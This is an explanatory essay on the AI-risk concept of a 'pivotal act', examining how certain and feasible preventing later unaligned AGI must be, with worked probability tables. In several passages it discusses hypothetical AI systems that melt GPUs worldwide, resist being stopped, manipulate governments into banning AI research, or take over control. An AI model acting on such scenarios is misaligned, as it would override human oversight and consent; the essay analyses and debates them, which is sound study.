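# What a pivotal act must achieve: certain prevention of later unaligned AGI, and practical feasibility

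## What is a pivotal act, and what is required of it?

A pivotal act is an action, usually carried out with the help of a very capable AI, that ends the danger of a later AI destroying humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and is used mostly on LessWrong and related forums about the long-term risks of AI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Alignment is the problem of building such systems so that their goals match what their makers, or humanity, want. An unaligned AGI has goals that differ from what they want in a way that makes it dangerous. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's bar for success at alignment is only a significant chance that anyone survives.

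Even if one laboratory builds an AGI that does no harm, others can still build a different one. Otto Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, calls this the evolutionary side of the problem. He argues that somebody will eventually build an AI with an unbounded goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that the existing harmless AIs will do nothing to prevent it. He repeats Yudkowsky's point that a sponge is harmless too. A pivotal act is meant to end the acute risk period, the time during which some group could destroy the world with AGI because nothing reliably stops it.

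### The definition and its guard

Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, dates the write-up of the term to 2015, on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Raemon recalls hearing people discuss it only from 2020, and it caught on in 2021, when MIRI released a series of conversations about alignment. Raemon suspects that most people picked the term up from context and never read the article.

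In that article, Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This definition excludes many things that matter enormously to people now alive but don't affect whether humanity has a future at all. Pivotal acts are also described as events that settle a win or drastically raise the probability of one.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters. The earlier text applied it to any event that would make a large difference a billion years on, and its first example was an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This made it hard to answer simple questions such as how difficult the easiest pivotal act is, because people asking that mean saving the world, and destroying it looks far easier. After a participant in a LessWrong discussion raised the problem, Yudkowsky agreed to a rewording, and "pivotal"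 now refers only to good events. Bad ones are called existential catastrophes, and "astronomically significant events" covers both. Readers had reason to be unsure, and the entry *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's wiki guesses at the meaning and lists, as a point to clarify, whether destroying the world counts.

Yudkowsky also calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people will be tempted to stretch its definition and should refuse to. He expects that when someone shows that event X matters less than people had hoped, its defenders will answer that X could still be relevant by some longer route. Nearly anything is relevant in that sense. In one of his examples, a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher would like to write about robotic vehicles and unemployment among truckers, a paper he knows he can finish. He can argue that unemployment slows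 growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race in AI. Each step may be true, but the paper is then only one of countless small influences on how friendly nations are, and the grant has paid for ordinary academic work. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody would need this sort of qualitative sorting if there were solid numbers for how much each project improves the odds, but he thinks such numbers are unlikely.

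### Which events count

His first example comes from a dialogue, *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, since that sounds safe. Bob objects that it is only as safe as the goal system that keeps it answering questions. They end up with a heavily confined machine that searches for proofs of theorems chosen in advance, within the standard axioms of set theory. A checker verifies each proof mechanically and then discards it, so that people learn only that the theorem is provable. Nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. The machine might advance mathematics, and mathematics is useful in alignment research, but this is the pool argument again. Other groups would still be building AGI, and alignment would remain unsolved. (If a reader thought of some spectacularly clever use for the machine, Yudkowsky adds, MIRI would reclassify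 it as a priority.)

In an example from Arbital, a machine uploads fifty researchers, scanning their brains and running them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a day outside is about 27 years for them. Yudkowsky counts this event as pivotal, although the uploads still have to solve alignment and may fail. The machine makes the uploads possible and gives them decades or centuries of unhurried research, when they would otherwise have had to race the rest of the world. The best strategy after the event is therefore drastically different from the best strategy before it.

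Yudkowsky illustrates the same test with a card game. A dealer draws cards from a deck containing a few aces, which stand for superintelligences (red ones good, black ones ruinous), and many other cards, which stand for things such as chess programs, trading systems and voice assistants. The dealing continues until an ace appears or another card stops it. However many harmless cards come up first, the aces are still in the deck. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither is one that slows the deal by 1%. A joker that permanently keeps every ace from appearing is astronomically significant, though not necessarily good, presumably because it keeps out the red aces too. Yudkowsky gives no threshold between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, and plenty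 of real proposals would fall in that range.

Three of the article's closing lists of examples include a way to raise human intelligence. An extremely expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points, but works unreliably on people who are already very smart, is listed as not astronomically significant. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to at least 120 is listed as borderline. Enhancement that makes the best enhanced humans qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones is listed as a potential pivotal act. The difference seems to be whether anyone becomes able to solve problems that nobody can solve now. The gene therapy would produce many more capable people, but none qualitatively smarter than the smartest people today.

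Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, are not pivotal acts because they leave alignment exactly as unsolved as before. Making a billion dollars on the stock market is not one either, presumably because money is an input to everything. An AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips is an existential catastrophe, since it settles the future for the worse. Unemployment caused by robotic cars is not, and neither is a mass malfunction in which the cars kill pedestrians but humanity recovers. Uploading researchers through brain scanning is a potential pivotal act, but a scan that reveals the brain's algorithms, and so leads rapidly to an unaligned AI modeled on them, is a catastrophe.

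The other potential pivotal acts are preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and designing nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules) that leads its operators directly to one of the other acts. Arbital counts a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only borderline, without saying why. A likely reason is that such a government would have the means to stop AGI projects, but might not use them well or keep them for long.

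### The system that would perform the act

Several of these acts are tasks for what Yudkowsky calls a task-directed AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that a bounded amount of effort completes it. If told to paint one car pink, the system paints one car and stops, rather than covering the universe in pink cars to improve its score. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this type a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own. Some genies only answer questions, and others barely modify their own algorithms. A third variety, used in the uploading example, is allowed to understand matter in depth but not to model human minds in much detail.

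A genie may be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can stop and ask its operators about an ambiguous order if it notices the ambiguity. Its builders can try to limit its abilities to what the job needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one job adequately is still hard, but it may be much easier than describing everything humans value. Yudkowsky estimates that the problem might drop from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But a genie also creates a moral hazard, because it gives its users great power for as long as they use it.

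The genie does not work out what its task will lead to in a million years, so people have to choose an order whose completion will end the danger. Yudkowsky therefore centers work on limited AI on the question of which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if it did that act and not some other things. Safety alone is trivial to achieve. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can perform a pivotal act. The dispute over weak pivotal acts is about whether anything can be strong enough to perform one and still too weak to be dangerous.

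Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on Arbital that restricting an AI to following orders makes it much safer. He argued that a genie that is safe because it consults people could replace most of the consultations with predictions of what they would say. The new system would fail catastrophically only if a prediction was wrong or if the original genie would also have failed. He expected most wrong predictions to do little harm, because an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that operators won't order their own deaths. He added that the original genie needs a human in every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful optimizer might seek out a proposal that people would approve by mistake. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie.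 If Christiano is right, a laboratory that limits its AGI to one chosen task gives up a lot of competitiveness for little safety, and has much less reason to search for a suitable task.

### "Melt all GPUs"

The best-known pivotal act, which Yudkowsky does not recommend, is to have an AI destroy all GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. Rice's wiki records the instruction to the AI as "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." These tiny machines would copy themselves, spread over the Earth's surface, find the computing centers and destroy the chips, without harming people or damaging vital infrastructure.

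The machines would also have to keep operating after melting today's chips, because people could make more. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal if the machines continue to prevent anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stop indefinitely, until somebody decided to allow it again. He does not count destroying every chip factory as pivotal, because he thinks people would rebuild them within a generation.

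He calls the example unrealistic himself, because getting nanomachines to operate safely in the open environment is a huge alignment problem, harder than the easiest pivotal act he can see. He uses it partly because it is unrealistic: he holds that any pivotal act lies outside the Overton window (the range of policies the public will entertain), and when this one makes listeners indignant, he can explain why nobody would really do it. He has not said publicly which act he considers easiest, so objections to nanomachines don't refute that act, and outsiders can't check whether it would work. Barten credits him with a later variant in which the AI subtly alters the world's GPUs so that nobody can use them to create an AGI. A commenter on Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) preferred fast-running emulations of the best human thinkers, much like Arbital's fifty uploads.

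### Two requirements

Arbital's article has no checklist of conditions for a pivotal act. Two demands nevertheless recur in the discussion around it.

One requirement is that the act must prevent every later unaligned AGI with certainty, whoever might build it. Barten gives the strictest version, that people are safe only if "no-one, ever, can build an unaligned powerful AI". He concedes that even melting all GPUs might not be enough unless the superintelligence also kept destroying all future AI hardware. Arbital's list includes something close to this, preventing all hostile superintelligences, though only temporarily in the nice case. The definition itself is weaker still, since it requires only a drastic increase in the probability of a win. The fifty uploaded researchers meet it without preventing anyone from building anything. The certainty requirement therefore applies to acts that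 work by stopping other people. Uploading researchers only postpones that requirement, since somebody would eventually have to use their discoveries to deal with everyone else's AGI.

The other requirement is feasibility, meaning that real people must be able to carry out the act with the means they actually have. Part of this is technical and goes back to Arbital's question about which task would make an AI safer to build. A commenter on Barten's post explained that Yudkowsky talks about pivotal acts to make people state exactly how they would use an early AGI to end the acute risk period, whereas rival plans leave the AI to work that out. According to this account, a "minimum" pivotal act is a concrete plan for a world that has only partly solved alignment.

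The remaining difficulty is political. Yudkowsky has written that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the people carrying it out must do, before and after they have a sufficiently powerful AGI, to execute the act and keep the situation from collapsing immediately afterwards. He said he did not know how to solve this part, but thought it looked much less impossible than alignment. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barten pointed out that preventing people from creating AI would probably go against their will, and that only a state could do so legally.

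Many people use the term without requiring that the act be certain to prevent later unaligned AGI or be feasible in practice. The FAQ entry *What are "pivotal acts"?* says the term typically means a unilateral action with powerful AI that aims to reduce existential risk significantly, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting who can build dangerous systems. It notes that Yudkowsky meant something more specific. Critch requires a single agent-like entity, whether a person, an institution or an AI, to carry out the act, a condition that Arbital's definition lacks. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, observed that many people associate the concept with a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI.

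Raemon objects mainly to people who apply the term to "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades". Raemon argues that many vague plans sound helpful, but that the world might still be in the acute risk period even after people carried out all of them. One critic replied that the term should be dropped because it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and nudges people toward heroics. Raemon did not entirely disagree, but answered that people who dislike the concept should stop using the word rather than dilute it. Another reader proposed "gigayear benefit" as a name too dull for anyone to misuse.

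Another commenter on Raemon's post pointed out that a delay can still qualify if it comes with a second plan. If someone has a plan that secures the future provided humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until alignment is fully solved.

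## How certain must the prevention be, and how long must it last?

People who want certainty that nobody will later build an unaligned AGI use "certainty" in at least three senses. The weakest is Arbital's standard of drastically better odds, which an act can meet while still leaving a sizeable chance of disaster.

Yudkowsky asked for more when he wrote on LessWrong that his GPU-melting machines would suspend AGI development "pending an unlock". On this reading, the prevention has no set end date and must stop everyone until the people who control it lift it, presumably once they know how to build an AGI safely.

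Barten's "no-one, ever" sets no condition under which the prevention may end, and since it mentions no probability, it literally allows no failures. Ending the prevention once alignment is solved would not satisfy it, because a careless or malicious group could still build a dangerous AGI, so Barten's evolutionary argument would apply again. Either the prevention must continue for everyone except the builders of safe AGI, or that AGI must take over enforcing it. Yudkowsky's demand therefore ends up close to Barten's, unless something that makes the prevention unnecessary is in place when it ends.

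One commenter, who thought that persistently burning all GPUs was clearly pivotal, objected to reading the term so strictly. The commenter wrote that the definition may be too stringent to be useful if an act has to guarantee safety until the Sun becomes a red giant, and that nobody demands this of any other solution. The objection seems right about a literal guarantee, but it doesn't settle how close to a guarantee an act has to come, or for how many years.

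### Bombing every chip factory

Somebody in the LessWrong discussion where Yudkowsky wrote about the unlock had proposed a much cruder act, launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. They were disputing the idea that only a dangerous AI could come up with a pivotal act, and pointed out that any person of average intelligence could have thought of this one.

Yudkowsky answered that the plan was big, but not what he calls pivotal. He expected people to rebuild the factories. Even if they didn't, the existing chips would remain, and after a generation of better algorithms the old server farms might be enough for AGI. He granted that the world would be different if the bombs had fallen ten years earlier, but he didn't think it would obviously be better.

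The proposer replied that this depends on how much time is left otherwise. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, another ten years would give five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. The proposer would "definitely" call that pivotal, but suspected that Yudkowsky would accept only solving alignment as pivotal. Another participant denied that the definition is so narrow, and Yudkowsky pointed to the GPU-melting machines.

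The two sides' disagreement depends on how likely researchers are to solve alignment in any given year. If the yearly chance is 10%, they have a 19% chance of success in two years and a 72% chance in twelve. In Arbital's card game, this would change the deck from mostly black aces to mostly red ones. If the yearly chance is only 1%, the same ten extra years raise the chance of success from 2% to 11%. That is more than a fivefold improvement, but humanity still dies in almost nine cases out of ten. The proposer counted the years the bombs would add, which gives little indication of whether they would be enough. Both calculations also favor the plan by assuming that research would continue at its old pace after a nuclear attack on the world's industry.

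The length of the delay is also disputed. When another participant called the plan unworkable, the proposer asked whether they disagreed about how hard it is to build a cutting-edge factory, or about whether AI is largely limited by hardware. If rebuilding took fifty years and the old chips never sufficed, the delay would be far longer than Yudkowsky assumed. If algorithms improve quickly, it might be less than ten years. The proposer had already conceded that the bombing would be a borderline case under the reworded definition.

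In a later discussion, an advocate of developing AI slowly under international control described the question as a curve relating the likelihood of solving alignment to the years of lead time. He expected years or decades of lead time to improve the odds substantially compared with none. Even a temporary delay can be pivotal in Arbital's sense if the curve rises steeply in its first decade, but a ten-year delay would help very little if the curve stays flat for fifty years.

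### A delay needs a second plan

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gives a cleaner way to decide such cases in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. His condition is that a delay of fixed length needs a second plan that finishes within it. Bensinger wrote that the pivotal acts he had seen from Yudkowsky avoid this condition because they allow a delay of any length. He prefers them because the assumption that "we'll be able to do very novel thing X within n years" often proves false.

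If six years is the planners' median estimate for the second plan, a six-year delay will be too short half the time, even if the prevention itself is perfect, so the delay needs to be much longer than six years. Bombing the chip factories fails Bensinger's test because its proposer suggested only general alignment research for the ten years and gave no argument that ten years would be enough.

Another commenter described a second plan, which was to delay AGI by ten years and use the time to solve alignment. This person expected alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but still too hard for OpenAI to solve within its lead over the rest of the world, which the commenter put at about six months. The two parts of the plan conflict somewhat, because a ban strict enough to hold for ten years may also keep researchers from seeing what an AGI looks like.

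Raemon agreed with Bensinger's condition but said that people who call a mere delay pivotal don't usually pair it with a solution. When Raemon pointed this out to them in person, they seemed not to have realized it. *A path to human autonomy* likewise says that technological delay helps if it gives people time to prepare but "isn't itself a solution".

An open-ended delay avoids the deadline, but it has to hold for longer. In the later discussion, the advocate of slow development argued against supporters of a global shutdown, which the participants imagined lasting perhaps thirty years. He said his group had run a number of wargames of this sort of regime and that the regime often broke down, though he added that there are ways to make it harder to leave. Wargames are weak evidence about real governments, but even a small chance of failure each year can add up to a large one over thirty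 years.

### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Let h be the residual risk, the chance in any one year that somebody builds an unaligned AGI despite the prevention. It covers every group that might try, including unknown ones. If h stays constant and the years are independent, the prevention lasts T years with probability (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly risk (h) | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
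|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A safeguard with a constant 1% yearly risk of failure has about a 90% chance of lasting a decade, but only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. A 90% chance of lasting T years requires (1 − h)^T = 0.9, where h is the yearly risk, so h = 1 − 0.9^(1/T). For a century, this is about 0.1%. The permitted risk shrinks in proportion as the period grows, so for the billion years in Arbital's definition it is about one in ten billion per year. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a safeguard was that reliable.

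Whether the prevention can later be lifted matters a great deal, because it determines how long the prevention must last. If the second plan takes a century, a prevention with a yearly risk of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of holding until the plan is complete. That standard is very demanding, but it covers a limited period. Barten's "ever" sets no end date, and with any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of lasting T years approaches zero as T grows.

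The result changes if the risk falls over time. If hₙ is the risk of failure in year n, the chance of never failing is the product (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × (1 − h₃) and so on. Suppose a prevention has a 5% chance of failing in the first year, and each year's risk is a fifth lower than the last: 5%, 4%, 3.2%, 2.56% and so on. The yearly risks never reach zero, but they add up to only 25 percentage points, and the chance of never failing is about 78%. During the first 25 years, this prevention is more likely to have failed than one with a constant yearly risk of 1%. After that it is less likely to have failed, and the gap keeps growing. About 20 of the 22 percentage points of failure risk fall in the first ten years, when the people in charge have the least experience with their safeguards.

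Prevention has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk of failure falls quickly enough. The yearly risks must add up to a finite total, and no single year's risk may be 100%. If the risk is 5% in the first year, half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third and so on, it keeps falling, but the total grows without limit. The prevention then has a 77% chance of lasting a century and a 34% chance of lasting a billion years, but over an unlimited time it is certain to fail.

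The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion about all threats to humanity's future in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He uses the term existential security for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The post *What is existential security* quotes his example. With a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% as long as it has survived so far. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord describes this as a risk budget for the whole future, which all generations must share. He also calls zero risk an impossible target and thinks that attempts to reach it may well be counterproductive. If he is right, nobody can fully meet Barten's demand, and the sensible substitute is a small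 total risk over all time.

Ord distinguishes between preserving humanity's potential, which means getting out of immediate danger, and protecting it, which means setting up lasting safeguards so that failure becomes almost impossible. An act that stops all current AGI projects preserves that potential, but Bensinger's second plan would have to protect it. Ord argues that a falling risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Better institutions and a better understanding of the risks also protect people in later centuries, so a constant effort can produce a declining risk. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent.

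The post's author adds a case that Ord leaves out. If the last stars die in a trillion years and humanity holds its risk at one in 100 trillion per year until then, the total risk is only about 1%, although the yearly risk never falls. But according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, another philosopher, considers it very unlikely that any present action could keep risk extremely low for millions of years, let alone eliminate it. A defender of pivotal acts could answer that a system that keeps guarding for millions of years is not much like an ordinary present-day action, though that assumes people can build such a system and trust it for that long.

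For AGI in particular, the risk would tend to rise if the prevention stayed the same. As Yudkowsky's remark about old server farms implies, better algorithms let people do more with the chips they already have. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years as knowledge spreads. The chance of lasting fifty years is then about 65%, compared with 95% if the yearly risk stays at 0.1%. The prevention therefore has to improve to keep the yearly risk constant, and improve faster to lower it.

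The formula also assumes that h is known, but it will be uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that the prevention is perfect and an even chance that it fails at a rate of 2% a year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in the table's second row, but the chance of lasting a century is 57% instead of 37%, because in half of the possible cases the prevention never fails. The certainty required therefore applies both to whether the act works and to how well the prevention holds up if it does. If the act has a 90% chance of working, and the prevention then has a 90% chance of lasting a century, the overall chance of success is 81%.

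### What has to continue after the act

A risk can keep falling only if something keeps reducing it. One reader of Mayer's post overlooked this and praised "melt all GPUs in the world and then shut down" as a pivotal act for an AI with one limited task. Another commenter answered that it wouldn't count, because the melting has to continue at least until the world is in a better situation. The system also has to survive the reaction of everyone who was using those GPUs, either because governments agree with the plan or because the system strongly resists being stopped. And people have to be able to stop it eventually, once they know how to build aligned AIs, or they lose most of the value of the future.

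The last two conditions are hard to combine. A system that nobody can switch off this year must let the right people switch it off later, so it has to identify those people and the right time. Persistence also removes part of the appeal of a task-directed AGI. Guarding against all new GPUs has no natural end, unlike painting one car pink, and the system must cope with whatever people invent to get around it.

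Mayer argues more generally that preventing a misaligned AGI takes a great deal of control, because the state of the world must be constrained so that none can arise. He thinks critics who dislike giving any entity so much power, but hope for regulation instead, overlook that successful regulation also needs a powerful body. He would count a global institution that could actually regulate AI as a pivotal act. The definition itself doesn't mention control, so even eating ten bananas in sixty seconds would qualify if it somehow kept anyone from ever deploying a misaligned AGI. But all the pivotal acts he knows of ultimately lead to some powerful controlling structure.

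Mayer's example of a human upload shows how control can come after the act. The uploaded person runs a million times faster than normal, can copy themselves, and can read and rewrite their own brain, but at first they control nothing outside the computer. Mayer expects that they could soon either gain enough power to deal with every existential risk themselves or solve alignment and hand the job to an aligned AGI, so either the upload or the AGI would end up in control. One commenter didn't trust an arbitrary uploaded person to be wise enough for this, and Mayer replied that there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading. He also worried about the upload's sanity, since a single person running that fast would be very lonely.

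The controlling structure can be distributed. Mayer imagines an article so clear and so widely shared that every reader comes to understand alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident. The author would need only an internet connection, and the control would be spread over the brains of all the readers. When asked, Mayer said the example assumes that nobody would build a misaligned AGI on purpose. The article also has to reach everyone who is liable to build one, now and in the future. That is a lot to assume, because new people enter the field every year, some future readers have not been born yet, and every person the article missed would add to the residual risk.

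A commenter suggested that durably changing a great many minds would be enough, and offered two stories about how this might happen. In one, a misaligned AI tries to take over the world, narrowly fails and kills tens of thousands to millions of people. The horrified major powers then ban all further AI development and enforce the ban by military means. The commenter stressed that this was not a recommendation. Mayer did not accept it as a pivotal act. He argued that governments that had seen such an attack might try to build their own AGI, perhaps because they thought others were rushing and that they could do better. He put the chance of the hoped-for outcome well below 50%, and probably below 10%. This is one of the few numerical estimates in these discussions of how likely an act is to work, and it illustrates his requirement that a pivotal act save humanity with "a very high probability".

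In the other story, a partly aligned superintelligence tells its makers that creating it was an extremely dangerous gamble. It manipulates the major governments into banning AI research, gives the public clear evidence of how much worse things could have gone, and shuts itself down. No machine remains to enforce the ban, so prevention depends on laws and memories, which may not last long enough. Mayer was more interested in a milder version, in which an AI supplies rigorous proofs or experiments showing how hard alignment is. He argued that false alarms would do little harm in this version, whereas wrongly believing that an AI is safe could kill everyone. But he also recognized that an AI able to produce such evidence might already be dangerous, and that it might mislead people about which problems remain.

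All this makes the word "act" somewhat misleading. One reader disliked the term because it suggests that a single action must remove the danger. Mayer answered that any sequence of actions can go under one name, and that a plan with many steps over a long time counts as pivotal if it saves humanity with very high probability. On his view, decades of guarding can be part of the act. This settles the terminology, but it also means that nobody can be sure on the day an act begins that it will be pivotal.

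### Pressure inside the winning project

Thomas Cederborg, in *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, argues that a project can remove all of its rivals and still be under time pressure. In his deliberately generous scenario, a group of people have been increasing their own intelligence with successive versions of a method, giving each new version to only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They build a limited AI that uploads them and gives them unlimited time to work, and competing projects no longer threaten them. The limited AI keeps everyone calm and sane, and it guarantees that their next AI will have whatever goal they decide to give it. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign, and can also take away the vote of members whose minds have suffered side effects.

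The uploads have a popular proposal for the sovereign's goal and originally plan to study it at length before deciding anything. Then the newest generation notices that the latest version of the method has changed its values. The others might discover this at any time and take away its vote. If the newest generation waits, it loses its say over many details of the sovereign, including how the AI should settle disagreements and what kind of off switch the AI should have. It may therefore decide that launching quickly, with some risk of a hidden flaw in the goal, is safer than losing control to people with different values. Its members are also the most capable minds, and probably the most persuasive. They could argue for haste with partly true reasons, such as the danger that the next generation's values will drift as well.

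People clever enough to build the sovereign might still fail to notice that its goal is bad. Cederborg argues that giving an AI a chosen goal takes a different skill from finding out what is wrong with that goal, just as putting a man on the Moon takes a different skill from predicting how a Moon program will affect society. Selecting people for skill at giving an AI a goal might even select against skill at finding the goal's flaws. His evidence that bad goals can escape notice is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This version uses a kind of parliament, which gives a large amount of extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. The flaw went unnoticed for many years even though the proposal was fairly prominent. Cederborg thinks that successfully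 building this AI would be massively worse than extinction.

Population change can create the same pressure without hidden changes in anyone's mind. In his other example, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, and launching a sovereign requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has that majority today, but a minority with different values grows every year. The majority therefore has a reason to launch while it still can, whether or not anyone has studied the goal properly.

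The post led to a dispute over the meaning of "pivotal act" that bears on the certainty requirement. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that an act must buy ample time to be pivotal. Another reader, Martin Randall, pointed to Arbital's fifty uploads, who count as pivotal even though they might fail, and Wentworth accepted the correction. Cederborg still changed his title, which now refers to shutting down all competing AI projects. He thought the old one implied that launching the limited AI was a good thing, and he wanted to leave that question open. Another commenter said that people may not be able to know in advance whether an act is pivotal.

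Cederborg then constructed a case in which the act was clearly good. An AI permanently shuts down all unauthorized projects just before one of them would almost certainly have killed everyone. Its maker has permission from the United Nations Security Council, and a global electorate will choose the goal of the AI sovereign that follows. Internal pressure forces a quick choice, and only one of the proposed goals still has an undetected flaw. If that goal wins, people live long and very pleasant lives, gradually lose interest in continuing, and die out within a few dozen generations without anyone minding. The shutdown meets Arbital's definition because it drastically improves humanity's chances, but it still leaves very little time to choose the goal.

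These scenarios are invented, and Cederborg does not estimate how likely they are. He says that one plausible path is enough to refute the claim that analyzing goals can safely wait. That is fair, but a planner would want to know whether such paths are common or rare. The scenarios also depend heavily on the voting rules. A limited AI that refused to launch any sovereign for the first hundred years would remove most of the reason to hurry. But somebody would have to choose that period in advance, and a group that expected to lose influence during it would have strong reason to oppose the delay.

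His argument does show that stopping outsiders cannot reduce part of the residual risk. Suppose a project holds the yearly risk from everyone else to 0.1% but has a 5% chance each year of launching a badly chosen sovereign itself. The chance of avoiding both for ten years is about 59%. Eliminating the outside risk entirely would raise it only to about 60%.

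## Why do groups that nobody can see make certainty so hard to reach?

Part of the yearly risk from outsiders comes from groups that the people behind a pivotal act have never heard of.

If an unaligned AGI kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake, so stopping 99 groups out of 100 may only delay that outcome. The people carrying out the pivotal act also don't know how many groups there are, so they can't tell when they have stopped them all.

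### Stopping the leader leaves everyone else

Yudkowsky's usual example is Facebook AI Research, Meta's AI laboratory. He objects to mild proposals, such as having a language model post well-argued scientific explanations on Twitter, because they would not stop that laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Even if someone did stop it, he adds, an open-source collaboration could destroy the world a year later. He expects five other actors to be capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors gain the ability. He argues that even if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

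In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky estimated that for three months to two years, only a very few actors would have AGI. This was his best case, which assumed people had already resolved many other social difficulties. He didn't derive the figures, but they show how little time he thinks the first project would have.

Barten's evolutionary argument relies less on timing. It holds that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI, however many harmless ones exist. He thinks many actors lack proper safety measures and could run a dangerous system on purpose or by mistake. The argument doesn't require any particular laboratory to be reckless, as long as there are enough attempts.

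Watching the few people who want to destroy the world would not be enough, because others could also develop dangerous technologies. Nielsen (2025), discussing such technologies in general in *ASI existential risk*, argues that a great many people want power over others, and that competition for it would push them toward dangerous capabilities. The problem is worse for unaligned AGI, because its builders may sincerely believe that their system is safe. Somebody would therefore have to watch well-meaning groups too.

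Nielsen's account of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also suggests that a large group can hide what it is doing. By the mid-1990s the cult had recruited more than 10,000 people, and its leaders were running chemical and biological weapons programs that most members knew nothing about. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police raiding the cult found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. Making sarin takes far fewer resources than training a large AI model, so the case is only weak evidence that anyone could hide an AGI project.

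### How reliable the act has to be

Suppose N groups would each build an unaligned AGI if nobody stopped them, and the act stops each one with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is r^N, the same formula as for yearly risk, with groups in place of years. For a 90% chance of stopping 1,000 groups, r has to be 0.9^(1/1000), or about 99.99%, which means the chance of missing any given group can be only about 1 in 9,500. With ten groups, it could be about 1 in 95.

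This assumes that every missed group succeeds. If a missed group had only a 10% chance of ever building an unaligned AGI, the required reliability for 1,000 groups would fall to about 99.9%. Enforcement could then miss ten times as many groups, but that would still be a very demanding standard for any kind of enforcement.

The planners also have to guess N, the number of groups. If they believe there are 20 groups and can stop each with 99.5% reliability, they will expect a 90% chance of stopping them all. If there are really 200 groups, the chance is 37%, and the planners may not find out until one of the other 180 builds an unaligned AGI.

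Even this is generous, because it assumes that the act works as well on unseen groups as on known ones. Raids on a list of laboratories would not stop one that isn't on the list. If there is a 20% chance that some unlisted group will build an unaligned AGI, then raids can't offer more than an 80% chance of safety, even if every raid succeeds. Yudkowsky's GPU-melting example has an advantage here, because the machines could destroy every chip without anyone identifying its owner, though they would still have to find the chips.

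### Are the groups really independent?

The 99.99% figure treats the 1,000 groups as independent risks, which is unrealistic. Chips, money and skill are concentrated, so one measure can stop many groups at once. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce advanced chips, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips.

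Suppose all 1,000 groups depend on new chips, and a control on the chip supply has a 95% chance of working. Then the chance of stopping all of them is 95%. If each group instead faced a separate control with the same 95% chance, the chance of stopping all of them would be practically zero.

If each of N groups has a probability f of getting through, the chance that at least one does lies between f and N × f, depending on how strongly their outcomes are correlated. For 1,000 groups with f = 0.01%, that is between 0.01% and 10%. Assuming the groups are independent gives 9.5%, which is close to the worst case, so this calculation overstates the difficulty wherever the groups depend on the same thing and an act can remove it.

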